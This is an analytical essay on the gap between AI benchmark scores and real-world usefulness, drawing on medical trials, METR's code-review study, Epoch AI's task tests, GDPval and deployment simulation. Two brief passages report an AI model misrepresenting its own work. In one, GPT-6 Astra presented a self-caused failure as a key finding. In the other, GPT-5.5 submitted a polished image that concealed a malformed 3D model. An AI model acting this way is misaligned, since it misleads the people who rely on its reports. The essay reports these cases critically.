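A language model then expands the use cases in three stages, and people review the results of each stage before the next begins. The model first writes titles and short descriptions, then adds users, benefits, risks and measures, and finally writes a narrative for each scenario and states what the evaluation should find out. The process produced 107 scenarios. Choong and colleagues also provide a rubric for judging scenario quality.

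For a bank, the main advantage is that people who know the work decide what belongs in the test, and readers can see how they decided. The worksheet also covers people whom usage logs leave out, such as a customer whose loan depends on a memo that a model drafted for someone else. But the process doesn't measure how often each task comes up. Six experts might all mention a task that comes up once a year, and the 107 scenarios could give it as much space as one that comes up every hour. Choong and colleagues describe their use cases as illustrations, not a full list for the industry. The scenarios also need inputs and reference answers or rubrics before anyone can run them, so the bank would still pay most of the cost of writing items.

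### When rare uses matter most

Weighting by frequency gives a thousand trivial requests a thousand times the weight of one serious request. In a 2025 study by OpenAI, 1.9% of ChatGPT conversations were about relationships, feelings or personal reflection, a share the researchers called "fairly small". A model that mishandled every one of these conversations would lose only 1.9 points out of 100 under such weighting. Yet The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched* reports that the US Federal Trade Commission had just ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to provide information about their products for an investigation into the potential harms of companion chatbots.

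How often people use models for a task can be a poor guide to its importance, even when safety isn't at stake. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) describes a study of 207,049 research sessions, in which data analysis was the main activity, at 33.7%. Scientists in a survey rated coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results than data analysis. A test for AI research assistants weighted by session counts would emphasize the tasks scientists delegate most often, which may be the ones models already do well.

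The alternative is to weight each use by what a failure costs. The expected loss per conversation is

$$L = \sum_k w_k\,(1 - p_k)\,h_k$$

where *p<sub>k</sub>* is the chance that the model handles a conversation of type *k* properly and *h<sub>k</sub>* is the average harm when it doesn't. Suppose that out of 10,000 conversations at the bank, 1,000 are about fees and 2 involve a customer whom a fraudster is coaching. The model gets 5% of the fee questions wrong, at an average cost of $10, and mishandles 20% of the fraud cases, at an average cost of $20,000. The fee questions then cost the bank and its customers $500 and the fraud cases $8,000, although there are 500 times as many fee questions.

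This calculation requires a failure rate for a rare use. Finding 50 real fraud cases would take about 250,000 conversations, so the bank would have to rely on fraud items written for the test, then weight their failure rate by fraud's real share of conversations. With 50 such items, a failure rate of 20% would still have a standard error of 5.7 points.

The harm is harder to estimate, because neither the test nor the chat logs record what happened to the customer. The bank could look at past fraud claims and complaints, but these leave out people who never reported a loss. It would also have to decide how to compare a customer's distress with money and whether a loss to the customer counts as much as a loss to the bank. In this example, the fraud cases cost more than the fee questions if the average fraud failure costs over $1,250, so a rough estimate would be enough to rank them. If the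 estimates are too uncertain even for that, the bank can set a minimum standard for each dangerous use and reject any model that falls below it, however high its average score.

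## Testing with real users: the medical advice trial

To find out what customers do after reading an answer, the bank would have to give its chatbot to some people and record their decisions. Bean, Payne and colleagues did this for medical advice in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomized trial published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Andrew Bean, the lead author, also led the review of 445 benchmarks.

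### How the trial worked

Three doctors wrote ten cases about people who fall ill in everyday life and have to decide whether to seek care. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. The underlying conditions included a common cold, pneumonia and bleeding around the brain. Each case also contained irrelevant details, such as the student's degree subject, so readers had to work out which details mattered.

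The three doctors revised each case until they agreed on the best of five next steps: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions they would consider, and their combined lists became the answer key for the conditions.

Between August and October 2024, Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 UK adults one or two cases each and asked them to respond as if they were the patient. They randomly assigned participants to use OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses. Participants chose a next step and named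 the conditions behind their choice. The conditions they named counted as a correct answer if at least one was in the answer key.

The researchers also gave each model the full text of every case, 60 times, with no participant involved.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
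| Relevant conditions per final answer from participants (95% interval) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 |
| Model alone picks the best next step | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and picked the best next step in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and picked the best next step in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did about as well as the model users at picking the next step, but had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of the model users named a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group did.

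The trial therefore compared people who used a model with people who used their usual methods. It did not test asking a chatbot and then checking the NHS website, as someone might at home. The participants also read about symptoms instead of having them. Someone in real pain might describe it better, or might be too frightened to describe it well.

Part of the gap between models and people may come from the scoring. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average. A model that lists five has more chances to match the answer key, so it can score higher without being better at diagnosing the case.

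### Where the right answers disappeared

The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of their conversations with participants, about 26 points below the 95% they reached when they had the full text. The share of participants whose final answer was correct was at least another 34 points lower. Even if every correct final answer had come from the model, only about half of the conversations with a correct suggestion would have led to a correct final answer. The real share was probably lower, since some participants presumably knew the answer already.

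Users had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants listed at the end, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random.

To see what had gone wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and case. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information that the model needed. One person with the gallstones case did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Seven of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later, but the other nine, 30% of the sample, did not. That share is close to the 31% of all conversations in which the model suggested nothing relevant, but 30 transcripts are too few to conclude that missing information was the main cause.

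The models also made mistakes. Two gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. Another two focused on a minor term in the user's message, such as "Saudi Arabia". One recommended both an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number to someone in the UK.

Two participants given the headache case told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only the second said that the headache had come on suddenly, which is an important warning sign of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as an example of inconsistent answers to similar messages, but the messages differed in that important detail. The advice to the first participant was still dangerous, and the model could have asked how the headache began.

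Some users asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the model could suggest. Others noticed a model's mistake and steered the conversation back to the right answer.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

Companies usually can't run a trial with 1,298 people before every release, so a cheaper test that predicted the results would be valuable. Bean and colleagues tried two such tests, both of which they added after registering their plan for the human trial.

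The researchers also tested the models on MedQA, a benchmark of questions from medical licensing exams. They selected the 236 questions that mentioned conditions relevant to the ten cases and compared each model's accuracy on them with its users' results for the same case. The exam scores were nearly always higher and largely uncorrelated with the users' results, so they gave little indication of which cases people would get wrong. In several instances, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly.

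The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than the size of the gap. Only six of the questions were relevant to the tinnitus case, and a score of 80% on six questions has a standard error of 16 points. Random error of that size can hide a real relationship. Three models are also too few to establish whether exam scores rank models correctly for use by patients. The table gives some reason to doubt that they do, because Command R+ did worst when it had the full text but mentioned relevant conditions most often in conversation, and its users had the fewest relevant conditions in their final answers. Some of these differences are small enough to be chance.

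For the other test, GPT-4o played the patient. It received the case and instructions to use simple language and not to invent symptoms, then consulted one of the three models. Each combination of model and case ran ten times, for 300 conversations. The simulated patients did much better than the human participants, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations and choosing the best next step in 57.3%.

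The simulated patients' scores were also poor predictors of which cases people would find hard. If the simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one case than on another, real participants chose the right next step only 2 to 3 points more often. For naming conditions, there was no relationship. This may be partly because the simulated patients behaved too much alike, while real people vary in what they notice and leave out. In 26 of the 30 combinations, all ten simulated patients chose the right next step or all ten chose a wrong one, so the repeats added almost no information. However, Bean and colleagues tested only one simulator with one set of instructions, and a simulator that forgot symptoms as people do might predict better.

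In *AI in Healthcare* (2026), the computer scientist Ehud Reiter argues that benchmarks can screen out really bad systems but cannot identify good ones. The trial fits that view, since all three models mostly passed the licensing questions but none helped people do better than the control group.

### Dividing the 61-point gap

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, used the trial's data to estimate how much each difference between test and use contributed to the fall from 95% to 34%. They write the gap as a sum:

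$$R_{\text{deployment}} - R_{\text{benchmark}} = \sum_a \Gamma_a$$

Each *Γ<sub>a</sub>* is the change in accuracy when one assumption of the benchmark stops holding. To estimate these terms, they changed one condition at a time:

1. With the doctors' text in a single message, the models were right 95% of the time.
2. With a single message in the patients' own words, they were right 83% of the time, a loss of 12 points.
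3. In full conversations with patients, they were right 64% of the time, a loss of another 19.
4. The patients' final answers were right 34% of the time, a loss of another 30.

The 64% is somewhat lower than the 69% average calculated from the trial's published rates for what seems to be the same quantity. With 69%, the first two losses would total 26 points and the last would be 35.

Raman and colleagues warn that the split depends on the order of the steps, and they intend it as a rough guide to which assumptions to test first. They did not measure how often the models are right in a conversation where the user passes on everything the doctors wrote, and the split between wording and conversation depends on that figure. If the models were right in 90% of such conversations, changing the format first would lower accuracy by 5 points and then changing the wording would lower it by 26, instead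 of 19 and 12.

They add that the total for wording and conversation stays the same in any order, but this is true only if the user's decision comes last. A researcher could also begin with the decision, by showing people the model's answer to the doctors' full text and asking what they conclude. Users' decisions preserved 34 of every 64 right answers, or 53%. If each step preserves the same proportion wherever it comes, putting the decision first would lower accuracy from 95% to about 50% at that step.

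| Order of the steps | Wording | Conversation | User's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording, conversation, decision (published) | 12 | 19 | 30 |
| Conversation, wording, decision | 9 | 22 | 30 |
| Decision, wording, conversation | 6 | 10 | 45 |

On this assumption, the user's decision accounts for the largest part of the gap in every possible order, but its share ranges from about half to almost three quarters. The published split into rough halves is therefore one of several reasonable answers.

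The 30 points are also what remains after subtraction, so they include the effect of every difference between the last two steps. *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, attributes all 30 to what patients do with the advice, and gives the example of a patient who dismisses a correct diagnosis of appendicitis. But if a model listed the right condition among several wrong ones, the resulting loss would also be counted as the patient's decision, although a clearer answer might have prevented it.

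### How far a broader dataset could reach

More exam questions would not help measure any of these losses, because they test models under conditions where the models already do well. A dataset of patients' own messages could measure the loss from wording, which is 12 points in the published split and perhaps half that if the losses are split in another order. A bank could do the same with old customer emails.

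Conversation is harder to put into a dataset. If a model asks where the pain is, a recorded transcript contains the answer only if the original patient gave it. Evaluators can partly avoid this problem by grading a single reply, using a rubric like those in HealthBench that could award points for asking about a missing symptom. To test a whole conversation, they need a person or a simulator to answer the model, and the simulator in this trial was a poor substitute for people.

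A dataset can't measure what users decide, however many uses it includes. The wording of the model's answers probably affects those decisions, so evaluators could at least use a dataset to check whether the answers state the most urgent possibility first. But they would need a study with people to find out whether this helps.

### Benchmark cards and staged evaluation

Raman and colleagues propose that benchmark makers publish a "BenchmarkCard", a short form that states what their test assumes. The makers fill it in once. Anyone who wants to rely on the benchmark then adds a column about their own deployment. This is a shortened version of the card for the ten medical cases:

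| Question | The benchmark | Does this hold for patients? |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the examples? | Experienced doctors | No, patients write their own messages |
| Do they contain all the necessary information? | Yes | Partly, since patients may leave things out |
| Is there one message or a conversation? | One message | No |
| Is the model's output the final decision? | Yes | No, the patient decides |
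| What does the score measure? | Whether the model is right | No, the result depends on what the patient does |

For the bank's benchmark of 1,000 questions, the second column would list the assumptions that annotators wrote the questions, that each came with the right paragraph, and that the score measures agreement with a reference answer. None of these holds for customers who type "you people took 40 quid off me again". The card takes very little effort to fill in and shows gaps that a map of topics and languages would miss, but it does not show how large they are.

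Staged evaluation is a way to find that out. The bank would first compare the card with its plans for the chatbot. It would then collect real customer messages and conversations, measure how much worse the model does on them, and improve the model where the drop is large. Next, it would rank its assumptions about customers' behaviour by how much harm they could cause if wrong and how little is known about them. Finally, it would test the most important ones in behavioural studies or randomized trials. The cheaper tests come first, so a model that can't handle customers' spelling doesn't reach an expensive trial.

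Raman and colleagues answer the objection that this costs too much by saying that tests of the first kind need only a few samples from the deployment. A few samples can reveal a large drop in accuracy but easily miss a moderate one. With 50 messages and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 5.7 points, about half the loss they attribute to wording.

The last step of the procedure is also weak, because a test can accurately predict a bad result. Raman and colleagues write that practitioners can safely deploy once the remaining drop is small enough. If the medical benchmark had predicted that 34% of users would name a relevant condition, the gap would have closed, but the chatbot would still have been worse than a search engine. The bank needs a minimum standard for results among users as well as a small gap. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet shown that the cards improve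 deployment decisions.

### Newer models, real patients and clinics

The three models in the trial are now more than two years old, and developers have since released much stronger ones. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but were unsure whether users would benefit. A better model could gain only about 5 points at naming conditions from the full text, but it could improve much more in conversation by asking better questions and explaining its answers more clearly.

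Tests of newer models without users mostly measure what earlier models already did well. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports on a study of 21 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Flash, on 29 standard clinical cases. All of them reached the correct final diagnosis over 90% of the time but did poorly at listing the other conditions a doctor should consider. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), a study with no human participants, attributes some of health chatbots' apparent mistakes about urgency to how researchers posed the questions.

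The most favourable evidence from patients comes from a Google study, *SymptomAI* (Breda and Sunshine, 2026), in which 13,917 people discussed their own symptoms with one of five chatbots built on Gemini Flash 2.0. Two weeks later, participants reported any diagnosis they had received from a healthcare provider. A panel of three clinicians read the transcripts, wrote their own lists of up to five possible diagnoses, and ranked the lists without knowing which were the chatbot's. They ranked the chatbot's list first 53.3% of the time, compared with about a third expected by chance.

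The full paper, *SymptomAI* (2026), reports that the chatbot's lists were also more likely than the clinicians' to contain the reported diagnosis, with an odds ratio of 2.56. At that ratio, if the clinicians' lists contained the diagnosis in half the cases, the chatbot's would contain it in about 72%. But the clinicians could not ask their own questions, and participants reported the reference diagnoses themselves.

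This study helps explain the loss in conversation. One of the five chatbots had no special instructions and let the user lead, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four asked follow-up questions, and all four were significantly more accurate. In the British trial, over half of the sampled first messages were incomplete, so a model that asked more questions might have reduced the loss. People also seem willing to answer such questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), participants discussing their own health valued a chatbot that asked for context, even when this delayed the answer by several turns.

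The comparison in the Google study ends with the chatbot's list of diagnoses, so it can't show whether people made better decisions with it. In *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment*, Cheng (2026) summarizes a study by Cotte and colleagues that followed what patients intended to do and what care they sought after using an AI symptom checker. Patients became less uncertain and used healthcare more appropriately. This is encouraging for such tools, but they don't necessarily use language models.

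Evidence of this kind is still rare. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of published research, found ten studies on assessing symptoms and managing one's own care, which relied mainly on self-reported views and use. In a trial in China, whose registration Syfrah reproduces, participants read one of 48 short cases, guess the cause and the care needed, then answer again after using either DeepSeek or a search engine. This design is useful because it lets the researchers see when participants correct a wrong guess after using a tool and when they abandon a right one.

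Professionals can also make poor use of good advice. Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* describes an analysis of almost 1,500 patient visits to Kenyan clinics where a language model advised the clinicians. The model's recommendations agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, and it corrected potentially risky decisions in about 8% of visits. But clinicians ignored just over 60% of its suggested edits to their notes, and they were more likely to adopt harmful recommendations than beneficial ones. The comparison between harmful and beneficial recommendations may depend on few cases if harmful ones were as rare as the 99% figure suggests.

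Evaluators could measure all of this together by following the design in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), which describes research at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Independent doctors rated the quality of care from patient records, the researchers tracked how clinicians used the tool, and staff phoned patients afterwards to ask how they were. Clinicians' opinions alone can mislead. Raman and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Abaluck and colleagues in which health workers preferred notes they had written with a model's help, although the model did not make them better at choosing which patients to test for conditions such as malaria.

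## Comparing scores with results in professional work

Participants in the medical trial had trouble telling good advice from bad, but someone who pays for a chart or a software repair can usually judge whether it is good enough to use. Professional work therefore allows a more direct check on benchmark scores. Evaluators can give a model jobs that somebody needed done and have people who know the work decide whether to accept the results.

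### Two level models at Epoch AI

Epoch AI, the research group behind FrontierMath, also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) compared these two and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work, with the results graded by hand. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

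This was the second round of the test. In the first, from October, six models did 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and received about as much background as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

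The score is the share of a rubric's criteria that the work meets, and 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. In October, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a text limit for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

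A model can average 82% and still produce no acceptable work. Suppose a task has 20 criteria and a model has an 82% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. Its chance of meeting all 20 is 0.82<sup>20</sup>, or about 2%. If it met each criterion 99% of the time, it would meet all 20 on about 82% of tasks. Real mistakes tend to cluster, so flawless work is somewhat more common than in this calculation, but a rubric average can still rise a long way before anyone can use the work without fixing it.

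No model passed any task, but a model that fails all 11 could still have a true success rate of up to 24% on similar tasks (the 95% upper limit, since 0.76<sup>11</sup> is about 0.05). Epoch had also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. Removing it makes sense for tracking what models can't yet do, but it lowers the share of Epoch's work that models appear able to take over.

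The 17-point gap between the two leading models is uncertain too. If the gap varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 points, its average over 11 tasks has a standard error of 9 points, so 17 points would be a little under two standard errors. A different test of professional work reversed the order. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance, but reports that it was weak at software engineering.

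An overall index score can also hide differences between fields. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall to Fable 5.1's 164, but 164 to 167 on software. However, the two models tied on Epoch's tasks in October, so such a difference doesn't necessarily lead to a gap in real work.

### Telling the two kinds of failure apart

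Epoch's tasks differ from ordinary benchmarks in both their content and their grading, so the results can't show which of the two matters more. To find out, an evaluator needs three numbers. Let *P* be the share of test answers that pass the benchmark's own scoring, *Q* the share of those same answers that the people who need the work would accept, and *R* the share they would accept on real tasks. Then

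$$P - R = (P - Q) + (Q - R)$$

The difference *P* − *Q* is due to faulty scoring, because *P* and *Q* cover the same tasks and differ only in the judge. *Q* and *R* have the same judge but cover different tasks, so the difference *Q* − *R* is due to the benchmark's narrow range of tasks.

Suppose the bank's model scores 92% on the benchmark. Experienced staff read the same answers and would send only 80% of them to a customer, perhaps because some correct answers are rude. On real customer messages, they would send 65% of the replies. Of the gap between 92% and 65%, 12 points come from scoring, which a better rubric would help with, and 15 come from breadth, which questions about more uses would help with.

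### Whether maintainers would accept code that passes

The evaluation group METR measured the first of these differences for software. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark whose tasks developers checked by hand, counts a repair as correct if it passes automated tests. In a real project, a maintainer decides whether to merge the repair into the official code. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 repairs to 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The repairs came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

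Maintainers can disagree about good code, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human repairs, all of which the projects had already accepted. The maintainers did not know who had written each repair, and they accepted only 68% of the human ones. METR treats 68% as the best result anyone could expect and divides the models' acceptance rates by it.

By METR's published counts, about 56% of the models' attempts passed the automated tests, but maintainers would have merged only about 21%. Adjusting for human repairs raises the 21% to a little over 30%. METR estimates the remaining gap at 24.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.7, and concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the repairs that pass the tests.

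The standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%, which is based on only 47 repairs and could plausibly be from 55% to 81%. The gap would be about 18 points at the lower limit and 30 at the upper, so the adjustment changes the size of the gap but isn't the reason it exists. The maintainers may also have recognized some of the old human repairs, which would raise the 68% and make the models look worse by comparison.

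Some of the rejected repairs did not fix the problem or broke other code, which the tests had missed. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of attempts that passed the tests rose from 54% to 63%, but the share that maintainers would merge barely changed. Most of the improvement came from repairs that now worked but that maintainers rejected for poor quality.

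METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of better work. The models had one attempt, while human developers usually revise their code after a review, and clearer instructions might have fixed many of the complaints about style. METR also made the review easier for the models by telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests, although they would normally require tests.

Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that developers often write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works equally well. METR checked for this by having maintainers review 31 repairs that had failed the tests. The maintainers found a valid repair for only one of the 27 problems. With so few problems, the true share could be as high as 19%, but even then far more bad repairs would pass than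 good ones would fail.

This comparison provides little evidence about breadth. The human repairs in the sample changed about 17 lines on average, while those in an earlier, smaller METR study averaged over 500. A company that wants a model to do larger jobs would have to measure the drop from benchmark scores to professional results separately for those jobs.

### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

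OpenAI's GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both compare a model's work with a professional's, but their results differ widely on how much paid work models can do. In February 2026, the best score was 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. Part of this difference comes from testing different models, but GPT-5.2 was tested on both and scored 71% on the first and 2.5% on the second.

OpenAI picked 44 largely computer-based occupations from the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP. Experts then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) gives the example of an account manager at a medical equipment company who has to prepare a quote for a client.

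The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs instead collected jobs that clients had already paid for. For the *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, 358 freelancers from the website Upwork supplied 550 projects, each with the client's brief, the files and the finished work. The makers kept 240 after removing projects that were incomplete, impossible to reproduce or of poor quality. In one, the freelancer had to turn a scanned plan and some photographs into a floor plan and realistic pictures of a new bathroom.

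| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the tasks | Experts wrote them | Clients had paid for them |
| Usual output | Text, spreadsheets, presentations | 3D models, video, audio, graphics |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Question for the graders | Which work is better, or is it a tie? | Would a reasonable client accept the model's work as at least equal to the freelancer's? |

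Differences in grading probably explain little of the gap. Both tests use human judges, and both headline scores count work as a success if it equals the professional's. The Remote Labor Index may be somewhat stricter because its judges must also check whether the work satisfies the brief. But early models often failed in ways that any judge would notice. Amateurish quality was a problem in 45.6% of failures and incomplete work in 35.7%, and some projects had both problems.

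There is only weak evidence that the difference in length explains the gap in scores, though it seems a better explanation because a 29-hour job has more places to go wrong. Within the Remote Labor Index, models do no worse on projects that took people longer, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The best score in February on APEX-Agents, a test of banking, consulting and legal work that Brand and Burnham review alongside the other two, was 30%, less than half the best score on GDPval, although its tasks take people only two hours on average. But its makers had deliberately made the tasks hard for models and added irrelevant files.

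That leaves the choice of tasks as the most likely main cause. The Remote Labor Index includes only work that judges can assess by looking or listening, so it contains a lot of design and video, which models handle less well than text. GDPval tasks mostly involve research and writing, and they supply the information the model needs. The tools also matter, because early runs of the Remote Labor Index had a one-hour limit and lacked some relevant software. Brand and Burnham suspect that the first scores therefore understated what models could do.

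By July 2026, the best score on the Remote Labor Index was 15.8% (38 of 240 projects), from Claude Fable 5, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 20%. But models now had up to 24 hours and over 30 professional applications, and a second agent criticized their work until that agent accepted it or the budget ran out. The rise from 2.5% therefore reflects both better models and better test conditions.

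Mercor, a company that sells data to AI developers, reports GDPval scores on both OpenAI's public tasks and an extended set that it keeps private. Two of the models it reports on also have scores on the Remote Labor Index.

| Model | GDPval, public tasks | Mercor's extended set | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 8.3% |

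Fable 5 came last of Mercor's five listed models on the public tasks and first on the extended set. It scored 13 points lower on the extended set, while the other four scored 23 to 27 points lower. Developers may have trained the others on material closer to the public tasks, or the new tasks may be harder in ways that suit Fable 5. A buyer who saw only the public scores would have ranked these two models in the opposite order from the Remote Labor Index.

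Human judges are expensive, so the Center for AI Safety also built an automated one. This agent opened the files and decided whether a client would accept them, and the researchers tuned it to match human results for four earlier models. It then gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9% and Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8%, while human judges had found 6.25% and 8.33%. In the bathroom project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to produce an attractive picture, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed. A judge has to open the 3D model to notice this, and current agents have trouble operating the software needed to do so.

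Since the projects stayed the same, the error came from the scoring, and it was large enough to double or triple the result. The automated judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a correlation of 0.90 between the two rankings, so it would be useful for comparing models but not for deciding whether to rely on one.

The bank could learn almost nothing about its chatbot from the Remote Labor Index, which excludes customer service and all other work that needs direct contact with clients. GDPval contains at least one similar task, in which a government employee answers a question about a retirement savings plan by email. The bank should give that task more weight than either benchmark's overall score.

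### Twenty-eight cases of disappointing results

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, from May 2026, presents a broader collection of 28 cases from education, healthcare, software and law in which a system did well on some measure but was less useful in practice. It describes no search method or rule for including cases, and its table lists only disappointing results, so it can't show how often good scores lead to bad deployments. The stated number of cases also varies, from 28 in the abstract to 25 in the main text and 24 in the table heading, possibly because the four legal cases were added later.

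Many of the systems are not language models, such as a score for screening tenants and heart monitors that gave false alarms. Some entries do not describe deployments. One cites experiments on human memory to argue that AI-written summaries "plausibly" weaken learning.

Two cases illustrate how scores can go wrong. In one study, about 40% of the programs GitHub Copilot produced contained a known type of security weakness, which ordinary tests of whether code works don't detect. An American healthcare algorithm used patients' predicted costs to estimate how much care they needed, and Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score. Testing more programs or patients in the same way would not have revealed either problem, because the scoring itself was at fault.

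In other cases, the data covered too narrow a range. Software for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays had learned to recognize differences between hospitals and scanners, so it failed on images from elsewhere. IBM's Watson for Oncology relied on a small number of invented cases and one institution's treatment preferences, and clinicians reportedly called some of its recommendations "unsafe and incorrect". Evaluators could have found these problems by adding patients from other hospitals, without changing the scoring.

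### The case for trusting the scores

Defenders of benchmarks can accept all these gaps and still point out that models with higher scores have generally become more useful, and METR's data support this. Across the five models, the share of repairs that passed the tests rose by about 28 percentage points a year. The adjusted share that maintainers would merge rose by about 18 points a year, which is 9.6 points slower. The difference between these rates is uncertain. It shrinks to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR includes only the models that led the field at their release.

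In February 2026, Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his own job with AI, but it failed every task. By October, Epoch was using a model to make some of its charts. Brand and Burnham expect models to become more useful in practice as their scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index improve, although they think high scores would mean that people delegate more tasks, not that models replace whole jobs.

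Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* is more sceptical, noting that models had matched experts on GDPval while AI's economic effects remained limited. This is fairly weak evidence against the benchmark, because companies can take years to reorganize their work around a new tool. A maintainer's refusal to merge a model's fix is better evidence, because it assesses the work directly.

Defenders can also object that the hand-graded studies are small and specific to their settings. Epoch's tasks come from one research organization, whose staff may judge charts differently from other people. METR had four reviewers and calculated its standard error as if every repair were independent. Because the five models worked on the same 95 problems, the real uncertainty is larger than 2.7 points. Still, the gap appeared in all three projects. Three projects are too few to establish the size of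 the gap for all software, but they are enough to show that passing the tests doesn't guarantee acceptance.

The objection applies more strongly to using Epoch's results to choose a model for some other purpose. A bank has little reason to assume that a model that is better at planning AI experiments will also be better at answering customers. The long-term trend doesn't help the bank choose either, because scores and usefulness have risen together over generations of models, and the bank is choosing between two models from the same generation. The tests of professional work give conflicting results about which of those two is better.

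The bank can run its own comparison without much work, because customer service replies are much quicker to judge than floor plans. If the true acceptance rates are 82% for one model and 65% for the other, grading about 100 replies from each would give the bank an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At five minutes per reply, the grading would take about 17 hours.

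## Drawing test cases from real conversations

A bank that already has a chatbot can take the messages for such a comparison from its own records. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this on a large scale. Before the company releases a new model, the model answers messages that people recently sent to its predecessor, and graders count how often it misbehaves. OpenAI aims to predict the rate of misbehavior after release, such as 20 cases of harassment in every 100,000 replies. A hand-written test can't predict that rate because its writers don't know how often their questions come up in use.

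### The five steps

Suppose the bank's chatbot runs on model Y, and the bank is thinking of replacing it with model X. Deployment simulation, as Williams and colleagues call the method, would go like this:

1. The bank picks customer messages at random from recent conversations with Y. It keeps each conversation up to the chosen message and deletes the rest.
2. X writes the next reply, with the same instructions and tools it would have on the website.
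3. A language model searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. A grader labels every reply, using fixed instructions for each kind of misbehaviour. If 30 of 10,000 replies promise a refund that the bank doesn't give, the predicted rate is 0.3%.
5. If the bank switches to X, it grades X's real conversations in the same way and compares the rates with its predictions.

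Randomly sampling conversations makes a test largely match real use. Questions about fees and reports of stolen cards appear in the sample as often as customers raise them, in whatever language they use, so evaluators don't have to list the uses or estimate how common each one is. They don't have to write reference answers either, but they must write the grader's instructions and check that they work.

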